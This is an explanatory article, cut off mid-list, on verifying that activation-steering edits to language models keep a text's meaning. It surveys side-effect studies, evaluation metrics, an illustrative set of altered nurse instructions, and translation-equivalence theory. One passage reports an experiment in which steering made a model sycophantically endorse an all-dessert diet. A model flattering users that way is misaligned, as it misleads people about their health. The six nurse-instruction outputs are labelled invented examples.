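# How to verify that an intervention on a model preserves meaning

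## Activation edits and the texts to compare

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. While it runs, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. An activation edit changes some of those numbers during the run but doesn't change the model's weights, which are the values set by training. People use such edits to change one property of the output, usually its tone, style or language, without retraining the model.

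An activation edit can fail to give a text the intended property, which a reader notices quickly. It can also produce the property but change something else. For example, it might make a discharge letter friendlier but also change a drug dose. Detecting such changes requires comparing the meanings of texts, using methods from translation studies, linguistics and statistics as well as machine learning. The first step is to establish what the edit does and which texts are available to compare.

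### How an edit works

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes the steps by which a language model generates text. The model splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each one. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens, so the vector for "bank" ends up different in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It can select the most probable token every time or choose partly by chance.

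The vectors inside the stack are the activations, and in current models they often have more than a thousand entries. Most edits act on the residual stream, which Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, define as the representation passed between layers. The edit is an addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token position. The steering vector v is a direction that strengthens or weakens one property of the output, and the steering strength α is the number that multiplies v. The remaining layers process h′ = h + αv in place of h. Suppose h and v have two entries instead of thousands, with h = (2.0, 1.0) and v = (0.8, −0.4). A strength of 0.5 gives h′ = (2.4, 0.8), and a strength of −0.5 gives h′ = (1.6, 1.2).

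A value of α means little outside its own experiment, because papers scale the added term differently. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, use the formula unchanged. Lu and colleagues multiply the added term by the length of the current activation, and Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, multiply it by a factor specific to the layer. A strength of 2 may be mild in one experiment and ruin the text in another. The trade-off runs in the same direction across the experiments. Tran and colleagues warn that a larger α strengthens the style but may reduce fluency or distort content. When Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tried larger multipliers in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, human readers and a language model evaluator both found that the text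 got worse, so the researchers narrowed the range.

Experimenters also choose where in the text to apply the edit. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token position after the prompt, and Ong and colleagues add it at every position, including those in the prompt. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, edited only the last token of the prompt, or a few tokens starting there. Editing just one token often kept much of the effect. The model's earlier words become context for its later ones, so a single early edit can redirect a whole answer, and anyone checking the result has to read all of it.

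### Where the steering vector comes from

The usual recipe needs two sets of texts, D₊ with the property and D₋ without it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, write it as a difference of means:

v = (1/|D₊|) Σ a(p) − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(q)

The first sum runs over the texts p in D₊ and the second over the texts q in D₋. The function a gives the model's activation for a text at the chosen layer, and |D₊| and |D₋| are the numbers of texts in the two sets. If the activations average (1.0, 0.5) for the polite texts and (0.2, 0.9) for the impolite ones, the difference is the vector (0.8, −0.4) used above. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a generative model of particle-physics data, calls taking this difference the most common way to build a steering vector for language models.

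Zhu and Zhu built a politeness vector by running 100 polite and 100 impolite sentences through a model, recording the activation at the final token of each, subtracting one average from the other and scaling the result to length one. They tested it on four models. Steering politeness is still fairly new. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026), which uses a different inference-time method, describes the task as scarcely explored.

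Subtraction isolates politeness only if all other differences between the two sets average out. Panickssery and colleagues tried to ensure this by using pairs of texts that contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that in the ideal case, where every pair differs by the same vector, the mean of the differences equals that vector. With unpaired sentences, other differences may not average out. If the polite sentences come from customer service and the impolite ones from quarrels between editors, v also points from quarrels towards customer service.

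Politeness edits raise a more specific worry, because politeness and obligation are linked in ordinary usage. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013), five annotators rated each of over 10,000 requests from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. On a politeness scale centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7, the Wikipedia requests with "could" or "would" averaged 0.47 and those with "can" or "will" averaged 0.09. Statements about what the addressee is obliged to do were rated less polite than indirect phrasing. A vector from impolite to polite sentences therefore probably also runs, to some degree, from "must" towards something weaker.

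Braun calls such directions entangled. Two properties can change independently only if their directions are orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of the two vectors is zero, and in practice it rarely is exactly zero. Side effects are therefore common, as Ong and colleagues found across 67 behaviours. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* also points out that the difference of means concerns only mean responses, so strong responses in opposite directions can cancel out. A vector that leaves obligations unchanged on average may still strengthen them in one text and weaken them in another, which is a reason to inspect individual outputs.

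### Rewriting and open generation

The text that the edited output should agree with depends on the task. In rewriting, it is the source text in the prompt. Tran and colleagues, for example, give a model a source text and a sample of an author's writing. The model has to keep the meaning of the source while matching the style of the sample. Its output can be checked against the source, for instance by seeing whether it keeps the same numbers.

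The unedited output, which the model writes for the same prompt without the edit, is still useful in rewriting tasks because models make mistakes even without steering. If the unedited output already changes a threshold of 90 to 80, the edit did not cause that error. Users can check whether the text is safe to send by comparing the edited output with the source, but researchers need error rates with and without the edit to measure what it contributed.

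Open generation has no source text. Ong and colleagues' prompts include "Book me a flight." and a request for a scene in which an astronaut finds an unexpected object in the cabin. Such prompts don't fix what the answer must contain, so the edited output can only be compared with unedited output, which itself varies between samples. Lu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 512 mathematics problems per model and found that two correct responses to the same problem could differ in length by thousands of tokens with no difference in steering. If the astronaut finds a glove in the edited story and a key in the unedited one, that difference is not evidence of damage. Ong and colleagues therefore generate four texts per prompt at each of five steering strengths.

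Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling, but the original and edited texts may still diverge without any loss of content. If a politeness edit makes the answer open with "Certainly" instead of "No", the context changes for every later word. In open generation, the comparison therefore has to rest on something more stable than wording, such as whether both texts give the same answer to the question or whether one contradicts the other.

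In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) control the reading level of news articles by adjusting the model's output scores for individual tokens, a method related to activation editing but distinct from it. They tested the same method on two tasks, paraphrasing whole articles and continuing from one or two opening sentences. With the larger of their two models, the output hit the intended level in 84.5% of the paraphrases and 78.1% of the continuations, and they note that content is more likely to drift in continuation. Both percentages measure only reading level, so a paraphrase at the right level with scrambled facts would count as a success.

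### What a check needs

A check on meaning needs two texts, a statement of what may differ between them, and a rule for deciding whether they pass. The texts are the easiest of these to choose. They are the edited output and either its source text or the output the model produces without the edit.

The requested change is the property that the edit is meant to alter. Content is the part of the text's meaning that the edit should leave unchanged. What counts as content therefore depends on the edit, and the same difference can be damage under one edit and the purpose of another. Panickssery and colleagues steered a model for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and asked it about eating only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added the steering vector and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted it. The experimenters intended to reverse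 the advice, but an edit meant to change only politeness would have failed if it had done the same.

It is not always clear where politeness ends and content begins. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) illustrates a politeness rewrite by turning "You are wrong" into "I think you might be mistaken". The second sentence is more polite, but it also commits the speaker to less. Somebody has to decide, preferably before seeing any outputs, whether the lost certainty is part of the requested change or a change in content. The loss hardly matters in small talk, but it might in a referee's report or a safety notice. An and colleagues instruct their evaluating model to count "must" and "should" as signs of impoliteness and hedges as signs of politeness, which treats the lost certainty as part of the requested change. An edit tuned against such instructions can therefore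 score higher by weakening obligations.

The decision rule turns an observation about the pair of texts into a pass or a flag. Many rules use either entailment or embeddings. One text entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false. "The nurse stopped the infusion at noon" entails "The nurse stopped the infusion", but not the reverse, since the nurse may have stopped it at one o'clock. A rule can require entailment between the two texts. An embedding is a vector that a model computes to represent a text, or a word in context, with the aim of giving similar meanings similar vectors. A rule can require the two embeddings to be close, but someone must choose how close.

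### Measuring how good a check is

A check needs to be tested on pairs of texts for which people already know the right verdict. A pair is damaged if its content changed and sound if it did not. Sensitivity is the share of damaged pairs that the check flags, and specificity is the share of sound pairs that it passes. Sensitivity is also commonly called recall, and An and colleagues use it under that name for their classifications of tone and reading level.

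Suppose a check gives each pair a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more alike, and that nine pairs with known verdicts score as follows:

- sound pairs: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60
- damaged pairs: 0.92, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40

A rule that flags every pair below 0.75 catches three of the five damaged pairs (a sensitivity of 0.60) and passes three of the four sound ones (a specificity of 0.75). Moving the threshold improves one figure and worsens the other.

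| Flag pairs below | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.93 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

A check can score a perfect 1 on sensitivity by flagging everything, or on specificity by passing everything.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random sound pair scores higher than a random damaged pair, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The example has four sound pairs and five damaged pairs, which gives 20 comparisons. The sound pair at 0.95 scores higher than all five damaged pairs, the one at 0.90 higher than four, the one at 0.80 higher than three and the one at 0.60 higher than two. The sound pair therefore scores higher in 14 of the 20 comparisons, for an AUROC of 0.70. A tie would count as one half. An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates the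 two groups completely, and guessing would give 0.5.

Sensitivity and the AUROC depend on which damaged pairs the test contains. If the damaged texts are simply about another subject, almost any check will look excellent. Activation edits can also do subtler damage, so a test for them should include small meaning changes, in which altering a few words changes what the text claims or requires.

### One sentence and six edited outputs

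A single instruction can carry several of these small changes. A model has to rewrite the following sentence for a hospital ward, under an activation edit for politeness:

"The nurse must stop the infusion if the pressure falls below 90."

The content includes who acts, what they do, what they do it to, under which condition, and that the action is compulsory. Greetings, thanks, word order and the softness of the phrasing may change. The six outputs below are illustrative and were not generated by a model. V2 to V6 each change the meaning in one way and contain no polite phrasing, so that the change is easy to see.

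| Label | Edited output | Difference from the source |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Kindly note that the nurse is required to halt the drip whenever the pressure drops under 90. | faithful rewording, few shared words |
| V2 | The nurse should stop the infusion if the pressure falls below 90. | "must" becomes "should" |
| V3 | The nurse must stop the infusion if the pressure falls below 80. | 90 becomes 80 |
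| V4 | The nurse must continue the infusion if the pressure falls below 90. | "stop" becomes "continue" |
| V5 | The nurse must stop the infusion if the pressure falls. | "below 90" is missing |
| V6 | The nurse must stop the infusion and call the doctor if the pressure falls below 90. | "and call the doctor" is new |

The changes have different effects on the ward. At a pressure of 85, the source requires the nurse to stop the infusion, while V3 allows it to continue and V4 forbids stopping it. V5 stops treatment for a patient whose pressure drops from 140 to 135. V6 keeps the original instruction but adds a duty that nobody ordered. V2 is the least noticeable change and the most likely to result from a politeness edit, because polite wording is closely linked to weak obligation. It turns the rule into a recommendation, so a nurse who lets the infusion run at 85 no longer breaks a rule.

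The source contains ten distinct words. V1, the only faithful version, keeps four of them: "the", "nurse", "pressure" and "90". V2, V3 and V4 keep nine each, V5 keeps eight, and V6 keeps all ten. A check that scored versions by the share of the source's words they keep would therefore rank V1 last.

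## What steering changes besides its target

The six edited outputs above are invented. Most experiments on the side effects of real edits measure a model's behaviour, abilities or fluency, and few compare the meanings of two texts.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues measured side effects in three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They listed 67 behaviours, from using analogies to being cautious about numbers, and built a steering vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed the target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B.

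For each remaining vector, they looked for the widest range of steering strengths at which the text didn't break down. They counted text as broken down if it was too repetitive or if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by more than 20%. They then generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

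The slope of a straight line through the scores shows how fast a behaviour changes with steering strength. If an answer's average score for initiative rises evenly from 2.0 to 2.4 across five evenly spaced strengths from −0.02 to 0.02, the slope is 10 points per unit of strength. Ong and colleagues arranged these slopes in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Filling the matrix took about 128,000 generated answers per model.

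Even if steering had no side effects, testing the 3,432 relevant entries for one Gemma model at the usual 5% level would produce about 170 false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects reported. Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the entries remained significant, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for every steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and a few exceeded one point. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points.

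Initiative here means making suggestions the user didn't ask for, much as V6 adds a call to the doctor. It is part of a wider pattern in which about 64% of the variance in the matrix lay along a single axis, from terse answers to elaborate ones. Pushing a model towards elaboration probably makes additions like V6 more likely, and pushing it towards terseness probably makes omissions like V5 more likely. The matrix can't confirm this because it measures how much initiative an answer shows, not which facts it gained or lost.

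As a control, the researchers steered in random directions, which moved the scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. The control covered only six entries of the matrix and one random seed, but 0.007 is far below 0.20. The behaviour labels are less certain than the effects themselves. One of the researchers rated texts for 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, and the researcher's and model's rankings agreed closely enough to meet the study's criterion for only four of them.

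In Ong and colleagues' tests, the cosine similarity between steering vectors was a poor predictor of side effects. This measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of several refinements reached 23%. One problem is that a symmetric measure like cosine similarity has the same value whichever of the two vectors is used to steer, so it can't predict both side effects when they differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs.

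A politeness vector could weaken "must" even if it is orthogonal to a vector for obligation. Ong and colleagues similarly found that a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusing.

They had more success with a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently:

predicted effect = ⟨Wv, r⟩

The matrix W estimates how a change at the edited layer will look a few layers later, and the vector r detects the other behaviour there. The angle brackets denote the inner product. The researchers fitted both W and r on unsteered text. For the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. A tester can use such a forecast to decide which behaviours to watch, but still has to check the texts.

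### Steering compared with prompting

A user who wants a different style can also ask for it in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 control methods on two sizes of Gemma-2. Nineteen edit activations, two use prompting and two train the model further. The task was to make answers express a given concept from a full set of 500.

Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures whether the concept appears in the answer, and eleven measure side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, bias and the handling of harmful and harmless requests. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to prompts in other languages and how much it depends on the training data. For a side-effect metric on which higher scores are better, the loss is

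d = (x₀ − x_α) / s

where x₀ is the average score without steering, x_α the average at steering strength α, and s the length of the scale. The composite side effect is the mean of the eleven losses.

Every activation edit that raised concept expression more than the better prompting method also had a larger composite side effect. In that method, a language model writes a short instruction to mention the concept, and the experimenters put the instruction before the question. A-PSR, one of the strongest activation methods, raised concept expression on the larger model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2. It also worsened the eleven metrics by an average of 12% of their scales, which is a composite side effect of 0.12.

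The composite weights all eleven metrics equally, which is debatable, so Yang and colleagues recomputed it with a million random sets of weights. In over 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When they drew weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. The overall result is therefore somewhat less reliable for someone who cares about only one or two side effects.

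For each of the 15 metrics, Yang and colleagues score every answer separately, average the scores with and without the edit, and subtract one average from the other. None of the metrics compares an edited answer with the unedited answer to the same prompt, so changes can cancel out. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and an edit makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy is still 60% even though 20 answers have switched between right and wrong.

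The metrics for free text also measure things other than content. The evaluating model scores relevance only by whether the answer is on the topic of the instruction, and fluency only by the language. V2 to V6 are all fluent and on topic, so they could receive full marks on both.

This is reasonable for SteerScope's purpose. Its edits are supposed to add new content to an answer, even where the concept doesn't fit the question, so comparing the result with the unedited answer would flag the requested change. A politeness edit has a different aim, so the result on prompting may not apply to it. Prompting may well preserve meaning better than steering, but SteerScope doesn't test whether either method would keep the "must" in the nurse's instruction.

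### When general scores fall and when they don't

Severe damage does show up in general scores. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, formatting habits and impressions of public figures. GPT-4.1 rated the answers for relevance and coherence from 0 to 100. Relevance averaged 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models prompted with the behaviour. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting.

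Both scores fell steadily as the steering strength rose. The target behaviour typically peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, so steering beyond that point reduced quality without producing more of the behaviour. Bas and Novak describe steered answers that showed the steered behaviour instead of addressing the question, repeated themselves or didn't follow from one sentence to the next, and a reader would notice most of these faults without a test.

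Steering can make a model's free text incoherent while barely changing its score on a multiple-choice test. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models towards and away from six personas, such as "humorous" and "evil". They had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherence of the answers and also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the models' free text had become incoherent.

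Perplexity showed no clear relationship with coherence either. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, declined modestly, and only at steering strengths above the point where coherence began to collapse. The difference between MMLU and free text probably has to do with length, since a multiple-choice question needs only one short answer, while errors in a longer text can build on one another.

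A steering paper that reports a stable MMLU score has therefore shown that the model can still pick correct answers in an exam, but not that its ordinary prose is intact. A high coherence score would come closer, but coherence is a property of one text. V4 is perfectly coherent, yet it says to continue an infusion that the source says to stop, and a reader can detect that error only by checking the source.

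### How one steering study checks meaning

Tran and colleagues do use the source. Their method, Aspect-Aware Activation Steering (A3S), builds separate steering vectors for aspects of an author's style, such as tone and perspective, and merges them into one vector to imitate the author.

They report two meaning scores. One is the SBERT cosine, the cosine similarity between embeddings of the source and the rewrite. The other is a two-way entailment score from an NLI model, a classifier that labels pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. On both, higher means better preserved. With Qwen3-4B as the steered model, the averages were as follows:

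| Texts rewritten | SBERT cosine | Two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.821 | 0.781 |
| Tweets | 0.748 | 0.841 |
| Longer writing | 0.863 | 0.521 |

The two scores rank the three sets in opposite orders. The longer texts kept their meaning best by SBERT cosine and worst by entailment, while the tweets came last by cosine and first by entailment. A longer text contains more claims, and one failed claim can break entailment while barely moving the embedding of the whole text. But the NLI model may also be less reliable on long texts. The averages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and readers would miss the disagreement if a paper reported only one of the scores.

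An average also gives little information about how many rewrites are damaged. An average SBERT cosine of 0.82 could come from every pair scoring 0.82, or from 90% scoring 0.90 and 10% scoring 0.10. Tran and colleagues don't set a threshold below which a rewrite counts as damaged, so readers can't calculate an error rate from their figures.

Their results at different steering strengths show how much the baseline matters. In these tests, Llama-3.2-3B rewrote Reddit posts from the development set, which was used to tune the method. The style score measures similarity to the target author.

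| Steering strength α | Style score | SBERT cosine | Two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.196 | 0.807 | 0.724 |
| 0.1 | −0.220 | 0.863 | 0.910 |
| 0.3 | 0.170 | 0.910 | 0.901 |
| 0.5 | 0.409 | 0.761 | 0.704 |
| 0.7 | 0.344 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| 0.9 | 0.311 | 0.296 | 0.348 |

Surprisingly, both meaning scores were higher at a strength of 0.3 than with no steering. The unedited rewrites had evidently already strayed from their sources, and mild steering brought the output closer to those sources. At a strength of 0.5, the entailment score was only 0.02 lower than with no steering, but 0.20 lower than at 0.3. The edit looks almost harmless in the first comparison and much more harmful in the second. Both comparisons are correct, but if a paper reports only one, the choice can greatly change how harmful the edit appears.

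The final version of A3S searches for a suitable strength for each text instead of using a fixed one. The search rejects outputs that repeat themselves or break off, and penalises those that stray too far from the unsteered model's predictions, but it doesn't check meaning. It reached a style score of 0.480, higher than at any fixed strength in the table, with an SBERT cosine of 0.694 and an entailment score of 0.643. Both meaning scores are lower than at a fixed strength of 0.5, so part of the gain in style came with a loss of content.

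The paper's examples show such losses. One Reddit user objects that the football manager José Mourinho clearly still sees an important role for Wayne Rooney at the club. The rewrite, in another user's style, keeps the accusation that the reader is assuming Rooney is for sale. It then adds "no u r soooo wrong lol" but omits Mourinho, so it contradicts the reader without giving the original's reason. Another post says that a player signs a new contract extension "every year or so", and the rewrite drops the frequency.

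Tran and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 choose between rewrites from A3S and from TinyStyler, a system trained for style transfer. GPT-4.1 chose A3S in 74.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Its instructions were to judge writing style alone, so a rewrite could win even if it lost half of the original content.

### Edits that switch the output language

An edit can also make a model answer in another language. Almost every word then changes, so lexical overlap, the share of words two texts have in common, is useless as a check. The content to check is whatever a good translation would keep.

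SteerScope's cross-lingual metric measures whether an edit made for some other purpose still works when the prompt is in another language. This is separate from whether an edit meant to change the output language does so. Yang and colleagues gave the steered models the same prompts in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With the difference-of-means vector on the smaller model, concept expression rose by about 0.31 points both in English and, on average, in the other four languages. However, relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods compared. Testing only in English would therefore have understated the harm from steering.

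An edit that switches a model's output language may also introduce factual errors, which a program that only identifies languages would miss. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but under an edit for German it replies in fluent German that the capital is Sydney. The program would count this edit as a success. Finding the error requires comparing the content of the answers with and without the edit.

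To find out whether the edit caused the error, an experimenter could prompt the unedited model to answer in German. If it also outputs Sydney, the fault probably lies in how the model retrieves facts in German. If it outputs Canberra, the edit is the most likely cause. The unedited model's English answer alone can't distinguish these cases.

Small meaning changes are a particular risk between languages, because their grammars can express obligation differently. "The nurse must not stop the infusion" forbids stopping, but the German "muss nicht", which looks like a word-for-word match for "must not", means "doesn't have to". A German version with "muss nicht" would therefore leave the nurse free to stop, even though almost every word would correctly match the English.

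### Same output, different computation

All the checks so far look at what a model writes. Two identical outputs don't show that the model produced them in the same way, however. In the small example from the previous section, the edit turned h = (2.0, 1.0) into h′ = (2.4, 0.8). Suppose the answer to one prompt depends only on the first entry plus twice the second:

- without the edit: 2.0 + 2 × 1.0 = 4.0
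- with the edit: 2.4 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0

The output is the same, so comparing texts won't detect the edit, even though it altered the internal state. But if the answer to another prompt depends only on the first entry, the edit changes the relevant value from 2.0 to 2.4, which may be enough to change that answer.

In a less artificial example, Izawa and colleagues traced persona and style mainly to three attention heads, components of a layer that carry information between tokens. They set the outputs of these and other high-scoring heads in Qwen2.5-7B to zero while prompting the model to adopt a persona. The persona faded sharply, but coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable, so anyone checking only those two scores would have missed the change. The scores are also averages, so individual answers may have changed even though the scores did not.

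Researchers can also measure the disturbance inside the model directly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the idea that a model represents features as directions in its activations. If f is the direction of a feature that the edit should leave alone, the edit changes the activation along it by f · (h′ − h). They square this change and take its average over the untargeted features, which gives

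damage = (h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h)

Here Σ is a matrix that gives more weight to some directions than to others. Since nobody can list all of a model's features, they estimate it from the activations that ordinary text produces. In the small example, h′ − h is (0.4, −0.2). If the two entries were themselves the only untargeted features, the squared changes would be 0.16 and 0.04 and the damage would be their average, 0.10. (The researchers also scale all activations to length one, which the example leaves out.)

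When Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell as this measure rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. The measure may therefore show a loss of ability before anyone runs the benchmarks. It can't replace comparing texts, though, because a large internal change may leave a particular answer unchanged, while a small one may turn "must" into "should" if the model gave the two words nearly equal probabilities.

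How much the internal state matters depends on the claim. A hospital that checks one edited letter before sending it only needs that letter to be right. A researcher who says an edit changes politeness but not how the model handles obligations is also making a claim about untested prompts, and matching outputs on the tested prompts are weak evidence for that claim.

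## Equivalence in translation theory

Translators also write texts that share few words with their sources but should mean the same thing. They call this relation equivalence and have argued for decades about what it requires. In *Equivalence*, Rabadán Álvarez (2022) defines it as the relationship that binds a translation to its source and that explains why people take the two for "the same" text in different languages. She reports that scholars disagree on whether equivalence is what makes a text a translation, a useful tool for describing translations, or an obstacle to studying them.

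The debate applies directly to edits that switch the output language. Much of it also applies to edits of tone and style within one language, since the linguist Roman Jakobson argued in 1959 that rewording a text in its own language is a kind of translation.

### Nida on matching the text or its effect

Eugene Nida organised Bible translations from the 1940s onwards and trained many of the translators. In *Principles of Correspondence* (Nida, 1964), he argues that no translation can be fully exact, because no two languages give their words the same meanings or arrange them in the same way. Translators can only look for the closest equivalent, and he distinguishes two kinds of equivalence.

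Formal equivalence means matching the message in form and content. The translator renders poetry as poetry, sentence by sentence and concept by concept. A strict version also renders nouns as nouns and always translates a key term the same way, which helps a reader of Plato follow how he uses the term. Readers often need footnotes to understand such translations.

Dynamic equivalence requires that a translation's readers relate to it in substantially the same way as the first readers related to the original. Nida calls this the principle of equivalent effect.

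Nida's best-known example is Romans 16:16, where Paul tells the early Christians in Rome to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formal translation keeps the kiss and explains in a footnote that this was a customary greeting. J. B. Phillips's English version, which Nida cites with approval, has "give one another a hearty handshake all around". This tells readers to do something different, but a handshake is as ordinary a greeting for them as the kiss was for the Romans. Phillips's version preserves the meaning only if the kiss itself was not part of it.

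Nida holds that a dynamic translation must still reflect the meaning and intent of the source, so he rejects "mentally distressed" for "demon possessed", even though it sounds natural. When meaning and style conflict, he gives priority to meaning. V4 fails by that standard, however well it reads, because it tells the nurse to continue the infusion instead of stopping it.

The handshake example has attracted a lot of criticism. Translationista's *Farewell, Dynamic Equivalencer* (2011) describes a lecture in which the translation theorist Lawrence Venuti argued that the example was flawed and concluded that the principle behind it was invalid. The blog's author also dislikes the example but correctly calls this inference a fallacy, since a bad example doesn't invalidate the principle it illustrates.

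A more serious objection is that nobody knows how to measure the effect, or whose response to measure. Jeremy Munday's textbook *Introducing Translation Studies* attributes this objection to several critics of the 1970s and 1980s, but it is much older. Bible Research, a website on Bible versions, quotes the poet Matthew Arnold, who advised translators of Homer not to aim for the *Iliad*'s effect on its first hearers, because "we cannot possibly tell" what it was. Arnold wanted scholars with a feeling for poetry to say whether the translation affected them as the Greek did.

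This objection is weaker for activation edits, because the readers of both texts are alive. A tester can give the source to one group of nurses and the edited output to a similar group, and compare what they would do at a pressure of 85. But a politeness edit is meant to affect readers differently, so equal effect in general is the wrong goal. The tester has to separate the effects that should stay the same, such as what the nurses do, from those that may change, such as how they feel about the person giving the instruction.

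### Newmark's two kinds of translation

Peter Newmark, a British scholar who wrote widely used handbooks for translators, thought equal effect was "illusory". According to *Introducing Translation Studies*, he argued that a modern English translation of Homer can't affect readers as the spoken poem affected listeners in ancient Greece. He also asked whether readers should have everything "handed" to them "on a plate".

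Newmark proposed a different pair of terms in 1977. Semantic translation renders the exact contextual meaning of the original as closely as the second language allows. Communicative translation reproduces the original's effect as closely as possible. His example is a sign reading "bissiger Hund" in German and "chien méchant" in French. A semantic translation would be "dog that bites" or "bad dog". A communicative translation, meant to keep visitors safe, would be "beware of the dog".

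Newmark recommended semantic translation for serious literature and important statements, and communicative translation for most other texts, including technical ones. In his view, a communicative translation may even be better than its source, gaining force and clarity while losing some semantic content. That loss is acceptable in a notice on a garden gate but risky in a hospital protocol, which is a technical text and so also calls for communicative translation under his division. Newmark would presumably still reject V2, in which "must" becomes "should", because he judges communicative translations by how accurately they convey the message. But his division by type of text doesn't specify which content a reader can do without.

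### House on function

Juliane House, a German linguist, objects to judging translations by readers' responses. In *Translation Quality Assessment*, House (2001) argues that an equivalent response is useless as a criterion if nobody can measure it. She instead compares the translation with the original text.

In her model, an analyst first describes the source text under three headings. Field covers the subject matter and the social activity. Tenor covers the people involved, their relative power, the distance between them and the writer's attitude. Mode covers whether the text is spoken or written and how far it involves the addressee. These three make up the text's register. The analyst then identifies the text's genre, the class of texts that share its purpose. Register and genre together are used to state the text's function, meaning its use in a particular situation. Finally, the analyst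 does the same for the translation and compares the results.

How much should match depends on the kind of translation. An overt translation is openly a translation and lets readers observe a text that belongs to another culture. A covert translation works in the new culture as if someone had written it there. Rabadán Álvarez gives a sales report as an example. House requires different things of the two:

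| Level | Overt translation | Covert translation |
|---|---|---|
| Function | readers get access to the original function | same function as the original |
| Genre | should match | should match |
| Register | should match | may differ |
| Wording and text structure | should match | may differ |

In a covert translation, the translator may adapt the text to the conventions of its new readers, which House calls applying a cultural filter. For example, studies have found that German and English speakers differ in how direct they like to be, so a translator might have grounds to soften a request. But House assumes by default that the two cultures are compatible, and she calls a text adapted without evidence of a difference a "version" rather than a translation.

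A politeness edit resembles covert translation within a single language. The user allows the register to change, specifically the tenor, and expects the function to stay the same. This is difficult with "must" because the word expresses both the writer's authority over the nurse, which is a matter of tenor, and an obligation to act, which is essential to the function of a rule. V2 softens the authority but also loses the obligation. V1 softens the tone with "Kindly note" and preserves the obligation with "is required to".

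House also insists on separating linguistic description from judgement. Noting that "must" became "should" is description, and two people can agree on it even if they disagree about whether the change matters. A report on an edit is more useful if it lists such differences separately from its verdicts, so that readers with other purposes can judge the differences themselves.

### Koller's five types and the six outputs

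Werner Koller, a Swiss scholar, set out the most detailed of these schemes in a German textbook of 1979. As Pym (1997) recounts in *Koller's Äquivalenz*, Koller thought it empty to call a translation equivalent to its source without specifying the kind of equivalence. He distinguished five:

- **Denotative equivalence** concerns the things, events and facts outside language that the text is about.
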